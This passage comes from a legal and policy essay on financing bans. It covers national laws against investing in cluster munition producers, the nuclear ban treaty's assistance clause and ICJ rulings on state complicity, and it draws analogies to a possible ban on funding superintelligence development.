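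The French text of the law makes this depend on the investor's aim (*si le but visé est de contourner*, "if the aim is to circumvent"). If a bank wants to pay for a cluster bomb production line and buys the maker's bonds because a loan would be illegal, the purchase breaks the law. A pension fund that bought the same bonds for the interest would not break the law, even if it knew that the company made cluster bombs.

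A general corporate loan seems to be neither direct nor indirect financing. It is not direct financing because it is not for the cost of the weapon, and the definition of indirect financing mentions only shareholdings and investment products. Stop Explosive Investments concludes that the law permits general finance for producers. Beenes and Uiterwaal write that in their research they have never found a loan earmarked for producing cluster munitions, which is the kind of loan the ban on direct financing covers.

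The financing offence also requires an unusually strict form of intent. Swiss criminal law normally treats someone who knowingly accepts the risk of causing a result as having intended it, but a person who "merely accepts the possibility" of breaking the financing ban commits no crime.

A motion introduced in March 2014 in Switzerland's National Council, the lower house, would have extended the ban to every investment in a producer. The government argued that this went further than necessary to stop investors from circumventing the ban on direct financing, and the house rejected the motion in February 2016. By then, according to the Law Library of Congress, a Swiss campaign group had reported that Swiss institutions' investments in makers of nuclear weapons had grown since the law took effect. Liechtenstein added a ban with almost the same wording as the Swiss one to its own arms law in 2013.

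Luxembourg and New Zealand require only knowledge, a lower bar than the Swiss purpose standard, but it is unclear whether their laws cover general finance. Luxembourg's first draft banned "direct or indirect financing". Bankers and fund managers there objected that a bank could never be certain a client had no link to cluster munitions, and parliament adopted their proposed wording, "knowingly". New Zealand makes it an offence to invest funds "knowing that they are to be used" to develop or produce the weapon. A lender may know that a conglomerate makes cluster bombs without knowing that a particular loan will help pay for them.

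### The Dutch threshold for index funds

The Dutch rule is part of a decree on market abuse. Since January 2013 it has required financial institutions to take "adequate measures" to avoid buying or offering the securities of companies that produce, sell or distribute cluster munitions, or lending to those companies. The rule also covers companies that make essential parts, unless the parts have ordinary uses too, and companies that own more than half of a producer. It doesn't bind individuals or the foreign subsidiaries of Dutch institutions. The regulator does not have to prove that a bank wanted to help make the weapon or knew where its money went, because the bank's duty is to have working safeguards.

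Like Belgium's law, the decree exempts investments in specific unrelated projects. It also has two exceptions for small holdings. An institution may make transactions based on an index if producers make up less than 5 per cent of it, and may invest in another manager's fund if the same limit is met. A €10 billion fund could therefore hold almost €500 million of producers' shares. Stop Explosive Investments points out that these companies rarely reach 5 per cent of an index or fund, so the exceptions cover most funds that hold them.

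If a law with the same threshold counted Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta as producers of AI, however, ordinary index funds would lose the exception. All three develop AI models, and together they account for far more than 5 per cent of the main American share indexes.

The Dutch regulator, the Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), uses a list of producers to help supervise the rule. Representatives of financial firms and interest groups meet each year to agree on the names. The financial sector published the original list of twelve companies in 2012, but the AFM has not made the updates public. A bank must still avoid producers that are missing from the list.

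### Public money in Ireland

Ireland's 2008 Act covers only money from the state's Central Fund, which leaves out local authorities and private investors. Public bodies investing that money must "endeavour to avoid" companies that make cluster munitions, anti-personnel mines or components specifically designed for them. If they already own shares in such a company, they must sell them in an orderly way unless they are satisfied that the company intends to stop making these products. They may put money into an outside fund only after checking that there is no "significant probability" of it reaching a producer. They may still use index derivatives, which are contracts whose value follows a share index.

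Before parliament passed the Act, the national pension reserve fund had agreed to a government request to withdraw €27 million from six companies, so the government did not need the Act to move its own money.

The fund's successor had nineteen companies on its exclusion list in 2016, including Lockheed Martin. PAX had dropped Lockheed Martin from its own list of producers in 2013 because the company had stopped making cluster munitions. Exclusion lists can differ because their compilers use different definitions or because one list is out of date.

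### Italy's two laws

Italy's 2011 law ratifying the Convention on Cluster Munitions makes it a crime to "financially assist" anyone who makes or acquires these weapons. The penalty is three to twelve years in prison and a fine of €258,228 to €516,456. The law does not specify whether buying shares in a producer counts as assistance.

Campaigners wanted a more detailed law, and a senator's bill for one had been before parliament since 2010. The lower house approved a version in 2017, but the president sent it back because of its penalty provisions. Parliament passed Law 220 in December 2021.

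Italy's Law 220 bans all financing of companies involved with anti-personnel mines or cluster munitions. *Segnalazioni di operazioni sospette* (2022), a notice from the country's financial intelligence unit (UIF), explains that the law covers companies in Italy and abroad, whether they do this work themselves or through companies they control or are affiliated with. The UIF also created a category for banks' reports of suspicious transactions connected with these companies.

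Including affiliates makes the Italian definition much wider than the Belgian and Dutch ones. The civil code treats a company as an affiliate if another company has significant influence over it, and presumes such influence when the other company holds a fifth of its votes, or a tenth if its shares are listed. A technology company with a quarter of the votes in an AI developer would count as a developer itself under the Italian rule, but not under the Belgian and Dutch rules, which require more than half.

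The law, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2021), gave supervisors six months to issue instructions on how banks should comply. According to *Contrasto al finanziamento delle imprese produttrici di mine antipersona* (Naccarato, 2025), they published a draft in April 2023 and approved the final version in July 2024, about two years late. Institutions then had until February 2025 to comply. The instructions, from Banca d'Italia and the other supervisors, require institutions to check companies against publicly available lists and look more closely at high-risk clients.

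Italy has no official list, however. The pensions magazine IPE reported that investors were struggling without one and were examining about 600 arms and defence companies. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Plus24-Sole24Ore event* said the main difficulty in applying the law was the lack of verified, current information about the companies.

### No fines or prosecutions on record

Nobody appears to have been fined or prosecuted under any of the eleven laws. The Law Library of Congress reviewed eight of them in 2016, and Stop Explosive Investments reviewed all eleven in 2018. Both reports covered penalties and supervisors, but neither mentioned a case, and none seems to have come to light since.

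Gaps in several of these laws make them hard to enforce. Ireland set no penalty for prohibited investments, and Spain banned financing in 2015 without adding a matching offence to its penal code. Luxembourg, New Zealand, Samoa, and Saint Kitts and Nevis created offences but didn't assign an authority to monitor investors. A Swiss prosecutor would have to prove direct intent. A case would be easiest to bring under the Dutch rule, which has a regulator, a working list and substantial fines.

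The laws can influence investors even without court cases, because large financial institutions usually try to avoid a legal dispute over a small holding. By 2018, PAX had found 110 institutions with public policies against investing in producers. But no court has ruled on how far the bans extend, so the arguments about Belgium's missing list and general loans in Switzerland remain unresolved.

### Whether the money moved

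PAX's reports are the main evidence on the laws' effects. PAX reported worldwide investment in producers of $43 billion in 2012 and $8.77 billion in 2018. The 2018 figure came from 88 financial institutions, only seven of which were in states that had joined the convention: three in Britain and one each in Australia, Canada, Norway and Switzerland. Graf calculates that those seven had invested $27.5 million, about 0.3 per cent of the total.

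To produce these figures, researchers first looked for evidence that companies had made cluster munitions or their key components after May 2008. They left out any company that had publicly promised to stop within a year. Profundo, a research firm, then searched company filings and financial databases for investors. For the 2018 edition, it counted loans and help with selling securities since June 2015, along with the latest known holdings of shares and bonds. Beenes and Uiterwaal left out holdings below 1 per cent of a company's shares or bonds, or 0.1 per cent for Asian companies.

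Graf thinks the totals are probably too low. Many loans are confidential, the thresholds exclude small investors, and some state-owned producers have no visible outside finance. But the totals far overstate the money going to cluster bombs, since they include investment in whole companies. They could also include the same bond twice, once for the bank that helped sell it and once for the fund that bought it.

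The total fell in two steps, first in 2013, when Lockheed Martin left the list, and then by about $22 billion in 2018, when Textron and Orbital ATK left. In between, it rose from $24 billion to $31 billion, although five of the eleven laws took effect between 2013 and 2015.

The list of investors shows the same thing. Of the 104 institutions that left it in 2018, 63 left because their recorded investments were in Textron or Orbital ATK. Another 26 had made loans or provided services too long ago to count, and 15 had holdings that fell below the threshold. Some of these last 41 may have pulled back because of the weapons, but the figures don't show how many.

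The laws could still deserve some credit if pressure from investors made the companies stop. Beenes and Uiterwaal, like Graf, think this was at least part of the reason. But Textron announced that it would stop producing its cluster bomb in August 2016, three months after the US government suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia, which had been a customer. Orbital ATK made the rocket motor for the same weapon, so the end of that one product explains why both companies stopped. The evidence does not separate the effect of investor pressure from that of lost sales.

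The small number of investors in member states is also hard to attribute to the investment laws. France, Germany and Japan had joined the convention without passing such a law, and none of their institutions was on the 2018 list either. By then the listed producers were in Brazil, China, India and South Korea, and about 90 per cent of the money came from Chinese and South Korean institutions, which mostly financed companies in their own countries.

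### What the laws imply about the treaty

Graf counts the eleven laws as support for the view that the convention already bans investment. The Dutch government gave this view some backing in 2018, when it told the other parties that it had adopted its rule to ensure "full and effective compliance with the Convention".

The laws fit a narrower reading of the convention better. If the convention banned every investment in a producer, the Netherlands would be breaching it by letting index funds hold producers' shares, Switzerland by allowing ordinary shareholdings, and Ireland by not restricting private investors. These gaps do not prove that the governments read the convention narrowly, because states sometimes implement treaties incompletely. But since most of the laws do not ban all investment in producers, they are poor evidence that the convention does.

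Some legislators went further than any treaty required. Belgium's ban extends to depleted uranium, and Switzerland banned the financing of nuclear weapons five years before the nuclear ban treaty existed. Luxembourg's foreign minister told parliament in 2016 that the government was considering a ban on financing landmines, "therefore going beyond the text of the Conventions". The minister evidently did not think the Mine Ban Treaty already required such a ban, and that treaty's assistance clause is at least as broad as the one on cluster munitions.

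Even a government that believed the convention banned investment needed a new law before it could punish a bank for investing. Article 9 requires states to set such penalties for people and companies under their jurisdiction.

Italy's experience suggests that legislators also need to mention ordinary loans and share purchases explicitly. Its 2011 law made financial assistance a crime but left it unclear whether this included ordinary loans to producers or purchases of their shares. Italy took another ten years to pass a law that plainly covered both. If a country joined a ban on superintelligence and only made it a crime to assist the prohibited work, it could probably punish a lender who knowingly paid for a banned training run. It would be unclear whether the country could also punish someone for buying the developer's shares.

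## The nuclear weapons ban: funding a programme or investing in a company

The negotiators of the Convention on Cluster Munitions never discussed investment. When states negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, more than a dozen delegations asked for an explicit ban on financing, but the final text does not include one. Most of the delegations that argued against mentioning finance said the assistance clause, Article 1(1)(e), already covered it, but it is doubtful that they meant ordinary investment in companies.

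### The 2017 negotiations

A UN working group suggested a ban on financing in its report the year before the conference, and PAX proposed one to the conference in *Banning investment* (2017). At the first session, in March, Fiji, Jamaica, Nigeria, South Africa, Timor-Leste, and Trinidad and Tobago wanted the treaty to prohibit financing, among other activities. Nigeria and Timor-Leste wanted the prohibitions to bind private citizens as well as states. But the May draft of the treaty left out financing, along with transit and threats to use nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ban Talks Advance With Treaty Draft*.

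Delegations argued in June about whether to put financing back in. Don't Bank on the Bomb, a campaign run by PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), collected their statements, which the table summarises.

| Delegation | Name finance in the text? | The finance it had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | Yes | Financial services to companies that make key components |
| Indonesia, supported by Thailand | Yes | Money for nuclear programmes, especially those of non-state groups |
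| Kazakhstan | Yes, in a separate ban | Funding for nuclear weapons research, except research on disarmament |
| Cuba, Ecuador, Guatemala, Iran, Philippines | Yes | Not specified |
| Austria, supported by Mozambique and Sweden | No, "assist" covers it | A state's funding of another country's weapons programme |
| South Africa | No, the text covers it implicitly | Financing that a state knowingly provides |
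| Mexico | No, "assist" covers it | Not specified |
| Bangladesh | Preferably not, because "in any way" is already broad | Not specified |
| Ireland | Not for now | In March, finance provided by the state or on its behalf |

Austria explained its position most fully. Its delegate said that a government loan enabling another country to develop nuclear weapons would clearly be assistance, so a separate ban on financing was unnecessary. The delegate added that such a ban would raise the question of "activities of banks in our country", such as a loan to a company that makes some nuclear weapon parts among other products. Austria evidently wanted to avoid that question.

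During the talks, CPNN's *UN nuclear ban treaty negotiations* reported some states' objection that a ban on financing would be too difficult to implement. Switzerland and Liechtenstein had already made it a crime to intentionally finance nuclear weapons, which weakened that objection.

The conference adopted the treaty on 7 July by 122 votes to one, with one abstention (Sanders-Zakre 2017, *Banning the Bomb*). By then the negotiators had restored the ban on threats, but not the bans on financing or transit. The Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. According to Casey-Maslen, both had complained about the assistance clause: the Netherlands wanted definitions of "assist", "encourage" and "induce", and Singapore called the provision "not clear".

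Both sides thought the treaty should prohibit funding a weapons programme, so the rejection of a proposed addition on financing does not show that negotiators wanted to leave such funding out. The rejection is stronger evidence that they wanted to leave out ordinary investment. Peru asked for wording that would cover services to companies, and the conference did not adopt it. Austria warned against opening the subject of bank loans, and Sweden and Mozambique said they agreed with Austria on finance.

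Campaigners have since read more into these statements than they contain. Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Building on the Ban* (2017) reported that many countries had understood the ban on assistance to include financing, and had considered investment in producers contrary to the treaty's intent. The first claim is accurate, but of the statements the campaign collected, only Peru's clearly called for a ban on financing companies, although Ireland said its view of assistance had affected how it invested public money.

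### Two readings of the clause

In a commentary on the finished treaty, Casey-Maslen wrote that the clause bans funding a nuclear weapons programme, but that there is no blanket ban on investing in companies. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026*, which Casey-Maslen edits, takes a similar view of ordinary share purchases, although it describes all investment in the nuclear arms industry as contrary to the treaty's purpose.

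The treaty's wording supports this distinction. It forbids helping anyone "to engage in any activity" that the treaty bans, and a large arms company does many things the treaty does not ban. The ICRC lists financing the development or production of nuclear weapons as an example of assistance, but only where the money contributes significantly to that work and the state knows it will. The journal article *Treaty on the prohibition of nuclear weapons* cites the ICRC and Norwegian People's Aid for the view that the ban "is generally accepted to include financing". This is true of financing a programme, but neither organisation treats every investment in a producer as unlawful.

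Graf and the campaigners reply that banks almost never earmark loans for a named weapon, so under this reading the clause would have little effect on the industry's finances. Don't Bank on the Bomb argues that production cannot happen without money.

The clause would still require a country that joined the treaty to give up a great deal, even if its banks could go on lending to arms companies. Norwegian People's Aid found that 38 states acted in ways incompatible with the clause in 2025, more than for any other prohibition in the treaty. All were outside the treaty, and they included all 33 countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for their defence. Its report describes seven kinds of help that these countries give, including joining in nuclear planning, taking part in strike exercises and making key components. Only one of the seven is financial help, which includes ownership of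 companies in the industry.

The campaigners are right, however, that a loan's stated purpose is a poor test of whether it counts as assistance. If a company's only business is building missiles for nuclear warheads, a general loan pays for those missiles just as an earmarked one would, and the lender knows it. If leaving the purpose out of the contract were enough to avoid the clause, governments could easily evade Casey-Maslen's distinction.

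The ICRC's test of significant contribution deals with this case without banning all investment, because it depends on the effect the money will have in the normal course of events. A general loan to the missile company would count as funding a programme, but a small loan to a conglomerate with one minor nuclear contract probably would not. This reading fits the text and the negotiating record better than a blanket ban or a rule limited to earmarked loans, but it is harder to apply because someone has to find out what each company does.

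The same test would distinguish between companies that develop AI. A large general investment in Anthropic would be close to funding a programme, because its main business is training and running frontier models, but a loan to a retailer with a small AI laboratory would not be.

### Companies with a small nuclear business

Most of the difficulty comes from large companies that make warheads or missiles alongside many other products. Don't Bank on the Bomb counted at least 390 financial institutions that invested $498 billion in 27 such companies between January 2013 and August 2016. The companies worked on the nuclear arsenals of France, India, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States. The total covers investment in whole companies, as PAX's totals for cluster munitions do.

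The share of a loan that goes to nuclear weapons work can vary widely between companies. A hypothetical conglomerate gets 2 per cent of its sales from nuclear weapons work. If it spends a general loan of $1 billion in the same proportions, $20 million goes to that work. If aHypothetical specialist that makes only nuclear weapons components borrows $50 million, the whole loan goes to that work, which is more than twice as much.

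A legislator might try to solve the problem with a threshold, for instance by exempting companies that earn less than 5 per cent of their revenue from nuclear weapons. In this example, the law would exempt the conglomerate and cover the specialist, although the conglomerate does four times as much nuclear work. A similar threshold for AI could exempt a company like Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, and cover a much smaller firm that only trains models.

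Don't Bank on the Bomb rejects such exemptions and calls for national laws to cover every type of investment in every company involved in producing, developing or maintaining nuclear weapons. It argues that banks know where their money goes, and that nobody invests in an arms maker because it also makes toasters. But it concedes that banks' checks do not always reveal a company's nuclear work. An investor who missed that work would have a defence under a knowledge standard.

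The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counts a ballistic missile built to carry a warhead as a key component of a nuclear weapon, so a rocket maker can be a producer without handling warheads. According to the Monitor, a company that sets up a joint venture to make such components, and holds shares in it, could also be giving prohibited assistance, even if it contributes nothing material itself. The parent company therefore can't defend itself by arguing that nuclear work is a tiny part of its sales. Someone who buys a few of the parent's shares on an exchange is in a much safer position.

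Many investors avoid these calculations by excluding the whole company. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *3 things investors should consider* argues that companies that finance the industry have human rights responsibilities "regardless of how small their involvement". By 2022, PAX and ICAN had found 101 institutions with policies against investing in nuclear weapons, 24 more than in their previous report. Many cited the treaty as a reason, according to ICAN's *new report 101 financial institutions have restricted investments in nuclear weapons*.

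These policies are voluntary, and investors have also used treaties to justify continuing to invest. Don't Bank on the Bomb found that many institutions cited the older Non-Proliferation Treaty as grounds for exclusion, while a significant number concluded that the industry was a legitimate investment because the treaty does not ban nuclear weapons completely.

The amounts are also hard to interpret. Salisbury CND's *At Great Cost*, a local campaign group's summary of a later report, says that 260 institutions had significant financial ties to 24 main producers. The value of shares and bonds had risen, while corporate loans and investment banking had declined. Rising share prices can therefore increase recorded investment in the industry even when producers receive less new money.

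### What the parties have said since 2017

Cuba had wanted the treaty to mention financing, and declared on joining that Article 1(1)(e) prohibits "the financing of any activity prohibited to a State Party". Campaigners had drafted a broader statement for governments to use, which would have recognised "a prohibition on investments in producers of nuclear weapons". Cuba's wording clearly covers funding a weapons programme, but leaves open whether buying shares in a conglomerate finances the banned activity.

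The treaty entered into force in January 2021. At the first meeting of its parties the following year, the Italian asset manager Etica Funds spoke for 37 investors. It asked governments to apply the ban on assistance to every form of finance, including private finance within their jurisdiction, according to ICAN's *Financial Sector Addresses Meeting on Nuclear Ban Treaty*. The investors wanted to make it harder for nuclear weapons producers to borrow.

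The parties' main decisions since then have not taken up that request. Reaching Critical Will's *TPNW meeting of states parties sets out the next phase of work* reported that their third meeting, in March 2025, dealt with its working arrangements, a trust fund for victims and the environment, and the mandate of its scientific advisers. The meeting also set the date of the first review conference.

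That conference took place in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. By then the treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to Perera's *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (2026). Governments agreed on a declaration and nine decisions, but the published summaries list no decision on financing producers. ICAN's message on the outcome, reproduced in nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026), does not mention the subject either. The main financial issue was help for victims. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that governments agreed to assist communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating an international trust fund.

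Indonesia will chair the parties' next meeting, in late 2028. It proposed adding the word "finance" in 2017, so it may be more willing than most to put the question on the agenda. Until the parties adopt a common interpretation, each government can decide how far the clause restricts investment, as long as it reads the text in good faith.

### When the producers' governments stay outside

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor would hold a party responsible if a company on its territory made key components for nuclear weapons. The treaty does not bind the United States or France, so their companies may make the weapons and their banks may finance them. The assistance clause can affect those companies only if parties withhold their own money or stop their investors from supplying any.

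The parties do not control much of that money. Only five are in Europe: Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Malta and San Marino. Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States, which have very large banks and pension funds, are not parties. Ireland is an important exception because many international investment funds are legally based there.

PAX's research before the treaty suggests that many of the countries most likely to join had little money to withdraw. In the Latin American and African nuclear-weapon-free zones, whose treaties also forbid assistance, PAX found no institution with significant ties to the producers. Don't Bank on the Bomb suggested that investors there might be applying those bans. But local banks may have had little business with foreign arms companies anyway, and PAX found such ties in Australia and Singapore, two richer countries in similar zones.

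This weakens the campaigners' claim that only a broad reading would give the clause practical effect. Even if the clause banned every investment in a producer, it would not apply to most of the industry's investors. Governments also pay for nuclear weapons from public budgets, so a producer that lost some shareholders would keep its main customer.

AI developers depend much more on private investors, so a similar clause could matter more to them. Its effect would still depend on which countries joined. If Japan joined a ban on superintelligence and the United States did not, the clause could cover an investment like SoftBank's in OpenAI, but not one like Amazon's.

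## States that fund or permit funding: rulings of the International Court of Justice

A disarmament treaty binds only the states that join it, but the general law of state responsibility applies to every state. Under that law, a state can be responsible for helping another state act unlawfully, and financing can count as help. Three rulings by the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, show how far this responsibility extends. They concern Serbia's support for the Bosnian Serbs, investment in the occupied Palestinian territory, and fossil-fuel subsidies.

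### Article 16: helping another state to break the law

The International Law Commission finished its articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but the Court treats many of them as a statement of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. Article 16 makes a state responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if the helper acts "with knowledge of the circumstances" and the act would also be wrongful if the helper did it.

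Because of the second condition, Article 16 would add little to an AI ban, just as it adds little to the ban on cluster munitions. If Japan paid for a US government training run, Article 16 could apply only if both countries had joined the ban. An assistance clause would cover that case, and would also forbid Japan to pay if the United States had not joined.

Article 16 also covers only help to "another State", but the leading AI developers are companies. Lawyers have asked whether the rule extends to helping non-state groups, and Just Security discussed this question for governments that support armed groups abroad. The text of Article 16 gives little support for extending the rule to a company that trains AI models.

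The Commission's commentary makes it unclear what the helping state must have in mind. The article requires knowledge, but the commentary says that the state must give the help "with a view to facilitating" the wrongful act and must have "intended" this. Graf describes a split among scholars over these passages. James Crawford, who steered the articles through the Commission, and Helmut Aust think intent is necessary. Otherwise, they argue, almost any cooperation between states could become complicity, and states would cooperate less. Miles Jackson and Vladyslav Lanovoy rely on the article's text, and point out that state responsibility does not usually depend on fault and that a state's intent is hard to prove. Even Aust accepts that recent decisions lean towards a knowledge standard.

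Governments have done little to settle the matter, since only eight commented on Article 16 while the Commission was drafting it. In a paper on assistance in armed conflict for the think tank Chatham House, Moynihan (2016) calls the required degree of knowledge or intent a "difficult issue". *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, a scholarly proposal, would go further than either camp and hold a state responsible if it should have known.

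The dispute matters for a government that buys shares to earn a return, because it would usually meet a knowledge standard but not a purpose standard. The two standards are closer if a court treats near-certainty about the result as a form of intent, as criminal courts in many countries do.

The commentary lists financing among the forms of assistance. Like the ICRC's reading of the nuclear ban, it requires a significant contribution but not an essential one. Graf draws on a debate about international lenders, in which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) argued that its loans are too unspecific to be linked to any particular wrong because they support a country's general finances. Development banks usually lend for a named project, so the link is much easier to show. Graf infers that the kind of finance matters more than the amount. The IMF had an interest in that conclusion, but Crawford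 similarly thought that a donor state should not have to bear the risk that the recipient state will divert its money to something unlawful.

### Serbia's money and the Srebrenica genocide

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica. Bosnia and Herzegovina argued before the ICJ that Serbia was responsible under the 1948 Genocide Convention, which obliges states to prevent genocide and forbids complicity in it.

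Money was an important part of *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007). The government in Belgrade had paid the salaries of some Bosnian Serb officers and supported the economy of the Bosnian Serbs' self-declared republic. The Court accepted that the killers had relied at least partly on resources from this support, but found, by eleven votes to four, that Serbia was not complicit.

The Court held that a state cannot be complicit in genocide unless it "at the least" acted knowingly, and in particular was aware that the perpetrators intended to destroy the group. The Bosnian Serb leaders had decided to kill the men only shortly before they did so, and Bosnia had not conclusively shown that Belgrade knew of the plan while it was still supplying aid. Serbia's years of general funding for an army with a record of atrocities therefore did not amount to complicity in the genocide.

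Crawford took the words "at the least" as a sign that Article 16 usually requires more than knowledge. Lanovoy replied that the Court was dealing with genocide, a crime defined by the perpetrator's intent, and that its words should not be applied to other wrongs. Lanovoy's argument is stronger, because the Court explicitly left open whether an accomplice must share the intent to destroy the group, and so set only a minimum requirement for complicity in genocide.

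The Court did find, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide. This duty required less knowledge than complicity. It applied if Serbia was aware, or should normally have been aware, of a serious danger of genocide. Serbia then had to use whatever means were reasonably available to it, even if they might not have worked, and it had done nothing. The Court judged what a state could have done partly by its influence over the perpetrators. Serbia had a great deal of influence because the Bosnian Serbs depended on its military and financial support. Its payments therefore helped to show that it could have intervened, even though they had not made it an accomplice.

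The duty to prevent came from the Genocide Convention, and the Court declined to set a general rule for other treaties. Drafters of an AI ban who want governments to stop private funders would be wise to include a duty to prevent in the text.

The judgment binds only Serbia and Bosnia, although the Court tends to follow its earlier reasoning. The Court awarded no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian efforts would have averted the killings, but it ordered Serbia to cooperate with the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In 2010 Serbia's parliament condemned the massacre and apologised that Serbia had not done more to prevent it. The following year Serbia arrested Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb commander, and sent him to the tribunal.

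### Investment that helps to maintain an occupation

The Court dealt with investment directly in July 2024, in an advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly. The Assembly had asked about the legal consequences of Israel's policies in the occupied Palestinian territory, including the consequences "for all States". An advisory opinion does not itself bind any state, although the rules it describes may.

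The Court found by eleven votes to four that Israel's continued presence in the territory was unlawful. It found by twelve votes to three that other states must not recognise that presence as legal or help to maintain it. They must also avoid economic dealings that may entrench it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Implications of the ICJ Advisory Opinion for the EU-Israel Association Agreement* quotes a further duty to "take steps to prevent trade or investment relations" that help to maintain the situation.

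That last duty, to prevent investment relations, extends to private money. A government could comply with a ban on its own dealings by doing nothing, but to meet this duty it has to act on the banks and companies under its authority. The Court demanded less in its 1971 opinion on Namibia, when it told states to abstain from dealings that might entrench South Africa's rule there.

The Court's opinion sets no threshold for when an investment helps to maintain the occupation, so governments have to decide. A loan to build houses in an Israeli settlement surely does, but shares in a supermarket chain with one branch there are harder to judge.

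The judges could address every state because Israel had broken obligations owed to the international community as a whole, including the obligation to respect the Palestinians' right to self-determination. The obligations in a ban on superintelligence would not have that status at first. Members of the ban could agree to keep private investors from funding prohibited work, but they could not cite this opinion to show that a country outside the ban had to do the same.

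The General Assembly responded to the opinion in September 2024 by voting 124 to 14, with 43 abstentions, to demand that Israel leave the territory within a year. Israel rejected the opinion and stayed. Slovenia and Spain banned imports from the settlements in 2025, but the bans did not cover investment.

### Fossil-fuel subsidies and private emitters

The climate opinion of July 2025 is closer to AI's current legal position, because it concerns an activity that international law does not forbid. Some governments told the Court they doubted that states could be responsible at all, because emitting greenhouse gases is not in itself wrongful and every country does it.

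The ICJ said that customary law obliges all states to prevent significant harm to the climate system, whether or not they have joined the climate treaties. The standard is due diligence, meaning the care that can be expected of a state in its circumstances. A state is responsible if it "fails to take all measures which were within its power" to prevent significant harm, but not merely because harm occurs.

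Such a failure may involve producing fossil fuels, licensing exploration for them, subsidising them or not regulating the emissions of private companies. The word "may" matters because the Court did not declare every subsidy unlawful. Climate Action's *International Court of Justice Issues Landmark Climate Ruling* (2025) summarised the opinion as confirming binding obligations to prevent harm from fossil-fuel production and subsidies. That summary is fair but incomplete, because the judges added that responsibility "can only be established on a case-by-case basis".

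Under this reasoning, the subsidy is evidence about the state's own conduct rather than help with somebody else's wrong. The oil company that receives the money may have broken no law, and nobody has to prove what the government knew about the company's plans. A government that paid companies to drill while doing little to cut emissions would find it hard to argue that it had done everything in its power.

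The Court also addressed harm caused by many small contributions, a problem that the Commission's requirement of a significant contribution under Article 16 leaves unsolved. It acknowledged that the damage comes from the combined emissions of all states, and that some have contributed far more than others. It considered that a single state could still be held responsible. But a state seeking compensation must show that another state's breach caused its loss.

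A similar argument could apply to AI today, even without a ban. If a government subsidised the training of dangerous systems and required no safeguards, a neighbouring country might argue that the government had failed to prevent serious cross-border harm. No international court has accepted such a claim. The duty that the ICJ applied grew out of environmental law, and decades of climate science supported its finding about the harm, whereas the risks of frontier AI are more disputed. Even if a court extended the duty to AI, due diligence would more likely require safety rules for developers than an end to public funding.

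According to Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025), in *ICJ*, the judges were unanimous, but their opinion is advisory, like the one on the Palestinian territory. Governments disagreed during the proceedings about whether the climate treaties replaced the general rules on responsibility, and the Court held that they did not. A government that still disagrees can keep paying subsidies until another state wins a case against it, and the ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

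### Paying, and failing to stop others from paying

International law treats the conduct of a state's own organs as the conduct of the state. If a finance ministry lends to a weapons maker, the state has lent to it. A private bank's loan is not an act of the state, even if ministers know about it. The state can be responsible only for its own failure to stop the bank, and only if it had a duty to try.

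Suppose Japan joined a ban on superintelligence that contained an assistance clause and a duty to control private finance. A Japanese state fund then bought a billion dollars of new shares in an American company whose main business was the prohibited work. If the fund knew this, Japan would probably breach the ban as soon as the fund paid. If a private Japanese bank bought the shares instead, Japan would be in breach if it had passed no law against such purchases or had never enforced the one it had. If the bank had evaded a reasonable law by hiding the purchase behind a foreign company, Japan would have a good defence.

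A duty of due diligence is also stricter for states that can do more. A country with a large financial centre, detailed bank reporting and an experienced regulator would have trouble explaining why it had missed a billion-dollar investment, unlike a small country that learned of the deal from a newspaper.

### Norway's oil fund

Norway is the best-known example of a state that invests under ethical rules. Its Government Pension Fund Global (the "oil fund", formerly the Petroleum Fund) is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. It is worth more than 22 trillion kroner, or over $2 trillion, and holds shares in more than 7,000 companies. Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, manages the fund. Until November 2025, an independent Council on Ethics advised the bank on which companies to exclude.

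The Council mainly considered whether there was an unacceptable risk that a company was contributing to serious abuses, such as violations of human rights or the laws of war. This test is much broader than Article 16. It concerns future risk, so nobody has to prove that the company has already helped with a wrong, and the company need not have broken any law. Exclusion is a decision about which companies Norway is willing to own shares in, and does not imply that Norway would be legally responsible if it kept them.

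In August 2025 the fund excluded the American machinery maker Caterpillar, whose bulldozers the Israeli authorities had used in Gaza and the West Bank, from its investments. It also excluded five Israeli banks because they financed construction in the settlements. The fund thus treated the banks' lending as a contribution to the abuse.

The US State Department said it was "very troubled" by the fund's sale of its Caterpillar shares, according to Reuters' *Norway pauses wealth fund's ethical divestments*. The Council was about to look at technology companies. *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules* (The Irish Times, 2025) reported that finance minister Jens Stoltenberg said the fund might have to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet because of their work for the Israeli government. Stoltenberg objected partly on financial grounds. *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud,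 2026) quotes him as saying that leaving some of the world's largest companies would conflict with the fund's purpose as a broad global index fund.

On 4 November the Norwegian government put an urgent proposal to parliament to pause new ethical exclusions from the country's oil fund. Parliament approved it the same day, by 85 votes to 17 according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). Three days later the finance ministry replaced the old rules with the *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2025) and appointed a committee to review the whole system. The interim rules are still meant to identify companies that "cause or contribute to serious violations of fundamental ethical norms".

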